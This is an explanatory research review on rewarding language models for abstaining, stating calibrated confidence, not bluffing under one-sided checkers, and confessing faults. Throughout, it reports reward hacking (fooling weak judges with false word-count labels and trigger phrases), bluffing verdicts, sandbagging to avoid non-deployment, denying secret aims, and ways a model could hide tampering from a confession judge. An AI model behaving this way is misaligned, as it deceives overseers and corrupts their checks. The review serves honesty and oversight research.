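Zhang and colleagues instead set a refusal reward for each question in advance. They measure how often a version of the agent that never refuses gets the question right, raise that rate to a power called the courage factor, and subtract the result from 1. With a factor of 0.2, a question that the agent gets right 30% of the time has a refusal reward of 0.21, which is less than the average reward of 0.30 for attempting it. They also lower the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected across a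 batch.

With these rewards, the agent did not collapse even without the preliminary fine-tuning. With fine-tuning and a courage factor of 0.2, its accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, while the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 did worse on both measures. Zhang and colleagues warn that their agent might refuse more often on subjects that models tend to know less about, such as minority cultures.

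Pan, Zhao and colleagues (*TIAR*, 2026) keep the TruthRL reward but adjust the advantage that GRPO computes for abstentions. They raise it when most attempts in the group fail and lower it when most succeed. A version that changed the reward itself lowered accuracy by 0.76 points. They attribute the drop to the change in the group average, which left rare correct answers with less credit.

The evidence for their method is weak. They trained each model once, and the method beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets in abstention F1, a score that combines missed and needless abstentions. A fair coin lands heads at least 17 times in 31 tosses about 36% of the time.

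### Stating a confidence on every question

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and once it is in use, a separate rule replaces low-confidence answers with "I don't know." Because every response includes a confidence report, the learning signal can't disappear as it can when a model rarely abstains. Users can also change the confidence threshold without retraining the model.

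Their reward, like that of Damani and colleagues, adds points for correctness to a Brier score, but they recommend adding more than one point. With only one point, an honest report earns p² on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This curve is almost flat near zero, so a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence gets no push towards better answers.

With two points for correctness, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% across three runs. The share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to around 80%, and its average squared error in confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model, again in a single run, reached 94% accuracy with a squared error of 0.05. In these runs, a small classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal activity. The results show that this activity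 contains information about whether an answer is correct and that training improves that information, but they don't show that the model would report it in words.

Damani and colleagues directly trained models' written statements of confidence. According to MIT News, their method cut calibration error by up to 90% and kept or improved accuracy, on both training tasks and new ones. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2026), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues also trained models to state their confidence on factual questions, using a reward based on the logarithmic score.

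The "up to 90%" figure is the best case. Results from a study by He and colleagues, which used Damani and colleagues' reward as a comparison for its own method, show how much the benefit varies. The study trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions from mathematics and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When the models had to answer every question, the confidence reward gave about the same accuracy across eight benchmarks as ordinary right-or-wrong training, with 57.4% against 58.2% for the smaller model and 64.2% against 64.0% for the larger. On HotpotQA, accuracy was about 3 points lower with the confidence reward at both sizes.

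### Putting the target in the prompt

The method developed by He and colleagues states the confidence target in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried to train a model this way and failed, because the model behaved the same whatever the target.

He and colleagues trace that failure to the way GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards in each group. Most groups contain only one or two different rewards. If four answers are right and four are wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the target has no effect on the update. Removing the division let the penalties take effect, but the largest ones then destabilised training. He and colleagues therefore start with full penalties and gradually scale down the rewards for high targets. Abstention rates fluctuated sharply when they kept full penalties throughout, and the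 model never learned to tell the targets apart when they used scaled-down rewards from the start.

As the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Its accuracy still fell short of the 90% target on average. But on difficult competition mathematics, its accuracy generally met the target, even at targets slightly above the highest one in training.

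The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter model under each of three rewards. For every accuracy target from 0% to 90%, in steps of ten percentage points, He and colleagues measured how far accuracy on the answered questions fell short of the target, and averaged these gaps. For the model that states its confidence, they counted an answer only if the stated confidence reached the target.

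| Benchmark | Relation to training data | Right-or-wrong reward | Stated confidence | Target in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Same dataset | 3.8 points | 3.8 points | 0.9 points |
| MATH-500 | Same subject | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPQA (science) | Outside | 10.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | Outside | 26.5 | 27.0 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | Outside | 37.2 | 36.7 | 36.8 |

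Both confidence methods helped on science questions outside the training data, but neither improved accuracy much on SimpleQA. The model trained with targets got only 8.3% of SimpleQA questions right when it had to answer. Answering every question at that accuracy would have given it an average shortfall of about 37.5 points, almost the same as the 36.8 it had when it could abstain. It abstained on many questions, which spared users some errors, but it seems to have been hardly more accurate on the ones it chose to answer. Training can teach a model to act on an internal sign that it doesn't know something, but for obscure facts these models either lacked such a sign or had not learned to use it outside their training subjects.

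When the smaller model stated its confidence, its shortfall was exactly 9.0 points on four of the eight benchmarks, including school arithmetic, where it got 93% right. The measure gives that figure if the model never states 90% confidence and the accuracy at that target counts as zero. The shortfall may therefore come from caution rather than overconfidence.

It is still unclear which method is better. He and colleagues also computed an overall score that rewards useful answers and penalises errors. Stated confidence scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 to 0.214), and targets in the prompt scored higher with the larger one (0.261 to 0.236). In mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues found that training a model to abstain directly scored higher than applying a threshold to its stated confidence whenever errors were penalised. Each group compared its own method with a rival's, and none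 used a mix of questions built to cause the collapse that Che and colleagues describe.

### Calibrated but not candid

These rewards compare a model's answers with an answer key, not with its beliefs. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 45% chance on the other half. If it always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right, but it fails to report the difference between the halves even though it can tell them apart. A Brier score penalises this by 0.0625 points per question, but calibration error, the measure behind the 90% figure, does not detect it.

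Stated confidence appears to be a coarse signal even after training. A model that He and colleagues trained with Damani and colleagues' reward gave confidence only in multiples of 10%, though the prompt allowed finer values. Che and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kumaran and colleagues in which stated confidence followed a model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness. A model that firmly defends a wrong answer would then report high confidence in it.

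These experiments are also limited by their reliance on answer keys. Nearly all of the questions have a known answer, and often another language model judges whether a response matches it. Wei and colleagues checked their results with three different judges and found wrong-answer rates between 18.2% and 20.2%, which is reassuring unless the judges share the same mistakes. The judge that Pan and colleagues used for testing had agreed with human annotators on 82.3% of cases. Che and colleagues restrict their claims to grading by a program, because a judge that sometimes gives credit for vague answers gives models an incentive to be vague.

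Most of the benchmarks also use neutral questions, so they can't show whether a model trained this way would give in to an insistent user. Researchers could check by putting a model trained to state its confidence under the kind of pressure that Ren and colleagues use in the MASK benchmark, and seeing whether its answers and percentages stay the same.

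## Experiments: checkers that can confirm only one of two answers

Unlike an answer key, many checkers can confirm only one of two possible answers. For example, one failing input proves that a Python function has a bug, but the function could pass any number of tests and still have one. Training a model to judge code may therefore require rewarding the verdict "correct" without proof, which lets the model earn that reward on buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, investigated when such a reward teaches a model to bluff.

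### Paying for a claim that nobody checks

In the code task, a model reads a short Python function with its specification and answers "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. For example, one function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a progression that starts at 1 and has a step of 2, the fifth term should be 9, but the function returns 7, so this input is a valid counterexample.

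The model earns r for a counterexample that the checker accepts, b for answering "correct" on any program, and 0 for anything else. On a buggy program, the model can bluff by answering "correct", which always earns b, or answer "buggy" and attempt a counterexample, which earns r only if the counterexample works. Bottman and Oblomkov had tests that would have exposed every bug, but they deliberately left these out of the reward so that each buggy program would represent one whose bug the available tests miss.

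The logic task uses Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules, and asks whether a statement follows from them. The model can support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a complete list of what does follow. A program can check both certificates, but an unproved "derivable" still receives a reward of b, to imitate the code task, where the checker can confirm only one of the two answers. When only answers with valid certificates were rewarded, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout training. Rewarding only valid certificates is the obvious choice wherever both answers have one.

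Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They measured honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, or of underivable statements that it calls underivable. Strictly, this measures whether the model's verdicts are true. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether the model knows that a verdict is false when it gives one.

### When an attempt beats a bluff

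Suppose the model gives n answers about a buggy program, of which k are bluffs and the rest are attempts that succeed with probability p. The expected average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. GRPO compares each answer with this average, which gives expected advantages of

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

Whenever a group contains both attempts and bluffs, training therefore favours attempts if pr is greater than b and bluffs if pr is less than b. The model should stay honest when pr/b is greater than 1, with p measured before reinforcement learning starts.

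On the harder version of the logic task, p was 0.66 and b was 0.6, so the reward r for an accepted certificate had to exceed 0.6/0.66, or about 0.91, for attempts to earn more than bluffs on average. With r = 0.725, an attempt earns 0.48 on average and a bluff earns 0.6. In a group with four of each, the average reward is 0.54, so bluffs are 0.06 above the group average and attempts are typically 0.06 below. With r = 0.97, an attempt earns 0.64 on average, which puts attempts 0.02 above the group average and bluffs 0.02 below.

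The outcomes differed as predicted. With r = 0.725 (pr/b = 0.80), honesty fell from 94% to 29% within 20 steps and to 1% within 40. With r = 0.97 (pr/b = 1.07), honesty in two runs fell to 56–57% and then rose to 71% and 77%.

Chow's rule applies again in mathematics, where "I don't know" is the answer with a guaranteed reward. The usual rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to each gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ, so the model should keep answering if λ is less than p/(1 − p). The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the limit at 2.34. It abstained on only 3% of problems when the penalty was about 1.9, and collapsed into abstention when the penalty was about 9.4.

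Across seven combinations of task, model and earlier training, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as honesty of 20% or less. The exact threshold is less certain, because both code models collapsed at pr/b = 0.95 and survived at 2.0, with undecided runs in between, and each result comes from a single run. The formula also assumes that GRPO does not divide advantages by the spread of rewards. Standard GRPO does, and Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would lower the threshold for the easier logic task to r = b.

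### Recoveries and early dips

The model's success rate, p, rises during training because the checker rewards only valid certificates and the model gets better at producing them. On the easier logic task, p started at 0.77, and four runs began at pr/b = 0.95. Bluffs earned more reward than attempts at first, and honesty fell, in one run to 6%. But attempts earn more once p exceeds about 0.81, and p passed that level while the model was still making some attempts. Honesty then recovered in all four runs, ending between 68% and 85%.

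To test whether the improvement caused these recoveries, the researchers ran a control called the lottery. It gives an honest verdict the reward r with probability equal to the initial p, whether or not the certificate is valid. The expected reward starts out the same as with the checker, but better certificates don't increase it. All nine lottery runs that started below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with the checker, five survived, two ended undecided and two collapsed.

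A run can recover only from just below the threshold. On the easier logic task, every run at 0.80 collapsed, and one of two at 0.93 survived. Bottman and Oblomkov used a simulation fitted to other runs to estimate that each of the three runs on the harder task had a 4–13% chance of recovering from 0.92. They recorded this forecast before those runs finished, and none recovered.

Runs just above the threshold have the opposite problem, an early dip in honesty. It comes from the correct programs in the training set, on which "buggy" is the wrong answer. Training quickly teaches the model to stop calling them buggy, and since the same network judges all programs, it also becomes less likely to call buggy programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step raises honesty only when

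p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the correct programs relative to that from the buggy ones. κ shrinks towards zero as the model settles on the right verdict for the correct programs. For the two code models, κ started near 1, so honesty should rise from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1.

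At pr/b = 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coding model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30 and recovered only to 39% by step 100. When the researchers trained the model with the same rewards on buggy programs alone, the share rose to 92% within ten steps, but by step 30 the model no longer called any correct program correct.

### Paying too much

A large reward for exposing bugs can have the same side effect even when the training set includes correct programs. Training the model to answer "buggy" on buggy programs also pushes it towards that answer on correct ones, and above a certain ratio pr/b, this effect outweighs the training signal from the correct programs. Measurements on the two code models before training put that ratio at about 2.2.

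The table shows the percentage of programs of each type that the models judged correctly. Results after training are from step 100, except for Phi-3.5-mini at 1.25, which trained for 200 steps.

| pr/b | Qwen coder, buggy programs | Qwen coder, correct programs | Phi-3.5-mini, buggy programs | Phi-3.5-mini, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
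| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2.0 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3.0 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At a reward of 3.0, the models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. A developer who measured honesty only on buggy programs would have rated this reward the best in the table.

On the test set, which contains equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, the coder's overall accuracy was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2.0 and 69% at 3.0. For Phi-3.5-mini, the figures were 69.5%, 72% and 69.5%. Even the best reward in the table improved the verdicts only slightly, and some of that gain may be due to chance because each setting was run only once. The usable range of ratios is also narrow, since honesty falls at first below about 2.1, and the models start to reject correct programs above about 2.2.

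### Paying generously first

Because p improves with training, a schedule could start with a high payment for certificates and cut it once the model has become better at producing them. On the easier logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model for 100 steps at pr/b = 3.0, which raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut r so that pr/b was 1.06 at the new success rate, though it would have been 0.95 at the original one. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. Models trained at the lower payment from the start fell to 6–48% honest before they recovered.

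On the harder task, the first phase rewarded only valid certificates and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. Three runs then continued with r/b = 1.39, which gives a ratio of 0.92 at the original success rate and 1.07 at the new one. These runs never fell below 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. Three runs that trained with r/b = 1.39 from the start fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%.

All three successful runs continued from the same improved model, so the researchers tested the cut three times but the generous phase only once. They also tried the schedule only on logic, where high rewards did little harm to verdicts on derivable statements. On code, the generous phase would have to stay below the ceiling, or the model might start the second phase already calling correct programs buggy.

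### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that labels every statement derivable might have lost the ability to tell derivable statements from underivable ones. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the internal activity of the easier-task model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of that model. Given one derivable and one underivable statement, the probe ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. The collapsed models still represented the distinction even though their answers no longer reflected it, which supports describing their behavior as bluffing.

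However, the probe's scores had shifted, so with its original cut-off it classed 55–98% of underivable statements as derivable, much as the models now did. A developer who used the old probe as a lie detector would miss more than half of the false verdicts unless they reset the cut-off using statements with known answers. Also, a distinction that a probe can detect may not function as a belief in the model.

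### When reward rises and correctness falls

Bottman and Oblomkov knew which verdicts were bluffs because they had planted the bugs, but developers usually don't know which wrong answers their checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when a fixed checker accepts every right answer and some wrong ones.

Suppose the checker accepts 60% of a model's answers at first, and half of those are wrong. Later it accepts 80%, and 70% of those are wrong. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 24%. Moya and colleagues show that wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a larger share can lead the model to produce still more of them. In one of their simulations, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and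 then fell when the starting share was 30%, and declined throughout when it was 50%.

They also prove that the training record can't reveal the problem if the checker is its only source of information about correctness. The model would write the same programs, earn the same rewards and go through the same updates whether every accepted program worked or half contained bugs that the tests missed, so no analysis of the record could tell the two cases apart. A developer needs outside information to detect the problem. In the code task, for example, a developer who knew that half of the accepted programs were buggy would be suspicious of a model that called them all correct.

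Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are right. When an audit finds a wrong answer, their correction makes the model less likely to give it, and is meant not to slow the rise in the acceptance rate. They tested this by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

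This test favours audits, because the model had one obvious way to cheat and the auditor never made a mistake. If each audit took an expert an hour, checking a quarter of all accepted answers would be far too expensive for most training runs.

### Errors that slow learning and errors that redirect it

Many checker errors are much less harmful. Suppose a checker's rates of false rejection, α, and false acceptance, β, don't depend on what else the answer contains. A right answer then earns J = 1 − α − β more reward on average than a wrong one. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model of GRPO that training moves towards right answers when J is positive and towards wrong ones when it is negative. Errors that leave J positive therefore slow learning but don't change where it ends. In their tests on Python programming, accuracy rose when J was positive and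 fell when it was negative. Bottman and Oblomkov describe their threshold as the same law, with the reward for the unchecked claim in place of the false acceptance.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that random errors mainly affect the speed of learning as long as the reward remains informative. Its experiments compared several types of noise and model families at limited training budgets.

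Training can tolerate many random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, against 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment when 30% were reversed, although J was still positive. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so Qwen's tolerance for errors may not be typical. The studies also mostly measure accuracy rather than stated confidence, and even random errors distort stated confidence.

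Errors that follow a pattern can change what the model learns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers using a checker designed to make specific errors. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that fooled the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, so even a very high rate of false rejections only delayed them. But if a checker rejects every answer on some subject, the model can't work around it, because it gets no reward signal there.

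False acceptances lowered accuracy more. With an accurate checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the checker also accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the model could earn the reward by opening with that word, whether or not its sum was right. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output instead of doing the working that used to produce right answers.

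The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that learning levelled off when the checker accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side. Accepting them on only one side gave fewer false acceptances at the start but worse results, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently. The effect of the trigger phrases depended on how often the model already used them and whether the behaviour that came with them helped or hurt its arithmetic. By that standard, a bluff is an easy error to exploit, because it takes one word and the coder in the bluffing experiments already missed about a third of buggy programs before training.

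Real checkers make both types of error. Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that a rule-based mathematics checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model, so both should work if their errors are random. But language-model graders often accept certain phrases as answers, and a model can find those phrases. In one training run in the survey, 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted.

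A false acceptance can also recur without changing the direction of training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined code tests that accept the same wrong program every time. They report that these errors raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. They also report that the rewarded errors did not become more common over 800 steps. The wrong programs were specific to individual tasks, so the model may have had no general habit to learn from them.

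Occasional use of an accurate checker helps, but how often a developer needs it depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every ten steps restored most of the learning where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required one every two steps. Even then, the model in most cases kept producing the trigger alongside correct arithmetic. The faulty checker therefore accepted everything it wrote, and only the accurate checker rewarded it for getting the sums right.

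## Experiments: a separate reward for admitting faults

The model itself is a cheaper source of information than an expert audit. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to answer the user and then write a "confession", a separate report on whether the answer broke any instructions. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty.

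### How a developer requests and scores a confession

After the model gives its main answer, the developer sends it a system message asking for a report on that answer. In the report, the model must list every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, judge whether the answer followed each one, and list anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model then scores the report on whether the list of instructions is complete, the judgements are accurate and the uncertainties are covered.

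The main answer has its own reward, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style, and the confession never affects that reward. A model that cheated on a coding test keeps the points it gained and earns more for admitting that it cheated. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

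The scheme depends on letting the model keep its reward for cheating when it confesses. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a successful cheat and another if the judge accepts its report on whether it cheated, and the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials. A model that cheats and admits it earns 1.9 points on average, while one that cheats and denies it earns 1.5. If the developer took back the point for cheating whenever the model confessed, admitting would earn only 0.9 points, less than denying. A developer therefore can't use a confession to penalize the original answer without weakening the incentive to confess.

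The judge doesn't need to know whether the model broke an instruction. OpenAI points out that a developer who knew this for certain could penalise the main answer directly. Barak and colleagues want to add confessions to all of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, not just special tests of honesty. The judge also doesn't see the reasoning the model writes before answering. In replies to readers, Barak and colleagues say that including it didn't seem to help much, and that they want confessions to keep working if future models' reasoning becomes unreadable.

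### Why admitting might pay better than lying

The model might learn to fool this judge too. Barak and colleagues accept this but argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a model faces a hard programming task. An honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more on average. Suppose the confession judge is just as weak and accepts half of the model's false denials. Admitting the trick still earns more than denying it if the model can show exactly how the trick worked and the judge accepts that evidence more than half of the time.

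A model gets more reward on average for admitting a fault than for denying it when the judge is more likely to accept a true admission (probability a) than a false denial (probability d). Bottman and Oblomkov's threshold has the same form, with an admission in place of the counterexample and a denial in place of the bluff.

Barak and colleagues expect judges to accept true admissions more readily than false denials, because checking one fault that a model points out takes less work than searching a whole answer for faults. They also expect the worst misconduct to be the easiest to prove, because a model that cheated on purpose can explain what it did.

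A judge that accepts only 50% of denials on average can still reward a model for denying some of its faults. Suppose half of a model's faults are obvious and half are subtle, and the judge accepts 10% of denials for the obvious faults and 90% for the subtle ones. If the judge accepts 80% of admissions for both kinds, a model that always admits its faults earns an average reward of 0.80, and one that always denies them earns 0.50. But a model that admits the obvious faults and denies the subtle ones earns 0.85. The judge therefore has to accept admissions more often than denials for each kind of fault that the model can tell apart, and this is most likely to fail for the faults that developers are least likely to find.

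Hiding a broken instruction may also take little effort, because the model can leave it off the list. OpenAI argues that a truthful account is easier to produce than an invented one that holds up under the judge's scrutiny. That is plausible when the model has to explain how it met an instruction it broke, but leaving the instruction out requires no invention. Only the completeness score discourages omissions, and the judge can't lower that score for an omission it doesn't notice.

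One reader of Barak and colleagues' post gave an example of such an omission. A model has subtly tampered with a measurement and can report either the tampering or a few minor slips. If it reports only the slips, the judge has a 0.1% chance of detecting the tampering. If it reports the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of misinterpreting the explanation and marking the report as inaccurate. The model therefore gets slightly more reward on average by concealing the tampering.

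Barak and colleagues replied that they were looking at giving the judge more computing time than the model and heavily penalising any tampering left out of a confession. The penalty applies only when the judge finds the omission, so in this example it would have to exceed 49 points to make up the difference. He and colleagues found that much smaller penalties could destabilise training.

The reader suggested a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst fault the model accurately confesses. In the example, a bonus of about 0.05 points would be enough. But if the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about 4 points. With a bonus that large, a model that had done nothing wrong could gain by inventing a serious fault if the judge believed the false confession more than 20% of the time.

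### Whether the model knows what it did

A model can confess only to faults it has noticed. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The model's reports in these cases are honest but wrong, so a better reward for honesty wouldn't correct them.

Barak and colleagues hope that a model has an advantage over an outside monitor when it reports on its own work. The same network writes both the answer and the confession, so it can draw on its internal activity from when it wrote the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They have not yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own answers than on other models' answers. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that models still can't reliably report their internal states.

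Models can also make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model with no planted misbehaviour. When questioned, it still described specific, sinister-sounding goals, with details that came largely from the question. A detailed confession is therefore not good evidence unless something else confirms it, such as a line of code the developer can inspect.

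A more worrying comment under Barak and colleagues' post suggests that a model might write its confessions like the human simulator in the diamond example. If the model says "this is fine" about an answer whose fault no human would spot, checking the confession is as hard as checking the answer. The commenter expects confession training to help while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with, and to help much less once they are good at it.

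Another proposal is to plant subtle opportunities to cheat in the training tasks. The developer would know about each one and could reward models for reporting it, hoping they would also report cheats that nobody had planted. But a capable model might recognise the planted opportunities and confess only to those.

### Training against a judge that couldn't count

OpenAI tested the main argument by deliberately using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its reasoning that exact counts are hard and that it should approximate. It then labels its opening sentence "(12)", though the sentence has 11 words as printed, and adds similar labels to the sentences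 that follow.

The labels were a way of fooling the judge. As training went on, the weak judge gave the main answers higher marks, while a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. The confessions became more accurate even though the same weak judge graded them. By the end of training, the model confessed nearly 100% of the time when an answer broke the word limits. In the chef example, it reported that it had followed the instruction about the sport but not the one about sentence length, and mentioned that it had labelled the sentences.

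Barak and colleagues report that confessions were also highly accurate for answers that did meet the limits. This counts against the explanation that the model reached nearly 100% by confessing to a miscount every time. The experiment is good evidence that one weak judge can make answers worse and confessions better in the same training run.

The result doesn't show how common that outcome is, because a miscounted sentence is close to an ideal case for the theory. The model can prove the fault by pointing to a single sentence, and even a judge that is bad at counting can check one sentence more easily than a whole letter. There was also no comparison run that trained only the main answers against the weak judge and requested confessions afterwards, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the confession reward and how much from the model getting better at noticing its own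 miscounts.

### GPT-5 Thinking under stress tests

In a broader test, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, its 2025 frontier reasoning model, to write confessions. It then used tests unlike the training tasks to provoke the model into scheming, exploiting graders, breaking instructions and making things up. On average across these tests, the model broke an instruction without confessing it 4.4% of the time.

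OpenAI calculates that rate over all runs, including those in which the model behaved well, so it is lower than the share of violations that stayed hidden. A rate of 4.4% would mean that the model hid about 9% of its violations if it misbehaved in half of the runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. An average over many tests can also be low even when the model seldom confesses on one of them.

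Barak and colleagues' follow-up is more informative on this point because it separates runs with misbehaviour from runs without it. It compares confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. Another model was given a definition of the misbehaviour that each test was meant to provoke, and it sorted the confessions by how fully they disclosed that misbehaviour. The fullest confessions named the misbehaviour as the reason the answer had broken an instruction. Others mentioned it without counting it as a failure, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out or denied it.

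Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most of the untrained model's reports were already correct. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to say outright that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it wasn't sure whether it had.

This improvement is useful, but it may not mean the model became more honest. An untrained model that says it isn't sure may really be unsure. Training could have taught the model to check its work more carefully or to record faults under the right heading, and either would produce the same change. Tests that provoke bad answers don't necessarily give the model a reason to lie about them afterwards. To measure a change in honesty, researchers need a situation in which the untrained model knows about its fault and denies it.

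The trained model appeared to do worse than the untrained one on a test of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. In the test, the model is told it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, and some models then give wrong answers deliberately. Barak and colleagues read the failed confessions and found that most were borderline. In those, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

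A reader of their post thought this result deserved more attention. In most tests, a developer can attribute a missing motive to confusion, but here separate experiments that changed the stated consequences had shown that fear of those consequences drove the behaviour. The reader worried that confession training might make models more open about exploiting graders but less open about more serious misconduct. Developers might not notice, because more serious misconduct, unlike exploiting graders, often doesn't interfere with building a good product.

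Barak and colleagues replied that the result depends partly on whether the model is tested on admitting its wrong answers or on admitting its motive. They agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. To establish a motive, researchers usually have to change the situation, for instance by removing the threat about deployment, and see whether the behaviour changes. The judge can't do that from a transcript, so it can't reliably tell a true account of a motive from a convenient one. They said the regression needed more study before anyone deployed confessions.

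### Models that have a reason to lie

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested models in a situation that OpenAI's stress tests may lack. They gave GPT-4.1 a task, such as booking flights for a group of visitors, and an aim that they told it to keep secret, such as booking only on one expensive airline. When they asked afterwards whether it had a hidden aim, the model always denied it.

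The training fine-tuned the model to imitate 770 short conversations based on 385 school-level questions, and used no reward. The model answered correctly in half of the conversations and wrongly in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. After this training, the model almost always admitted to having a secret aim when it had one, and falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

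Narrow training in admitting factual errors therefore carried over to long tasks with hidden aims, but only under certain conditions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with the same wrong answers placed in the conversation, so that the model learned to admit errors without learning to make them. It then revealed no details of its secret aims on any task. GPT-4.1 was already about 99% accurate at saying whether its previous answer was true, so it may have had little to learn from these examples. If the same holds for confessions, rewarding them will do little on tasks where the model would have reported honestly anyway, so developers will need tasks on which it would otherwise lie.

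Another variant used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. In one version, the model learned to retract that answer and stand by the correct one, which contradicted what it appeared to believe, and its honesty about secret aims mostly disappeared. In the other, it learned to stand by its wrong answer and reject the correct one, and much of that honesty came back, even though every statement it learned to make was false.

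This result suggests that the difference between truthful and honest answers matters in training. A confession judge that is confidently wrong about what happened would reward the model for admitting faults it doesn't believe it committed, or for denying faults it knows about. This could add errors to the reports and also weaken the general honesty the training was meant to build. Li and colleagues trained a single model by imitation, so testing this would require repeating the experiment with a reward.

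Their training also made GPT-4.1 less obedient to developers. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the developer 72% of the time before training and 61% afterwards. The order to keep the aim secret came from the developer, so the model may have become more candid partly because it was less obedient. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed but is unlikely to be the main cause. They also warn that their results might not hold for aims that a model acquires in training and may be unable to describe.

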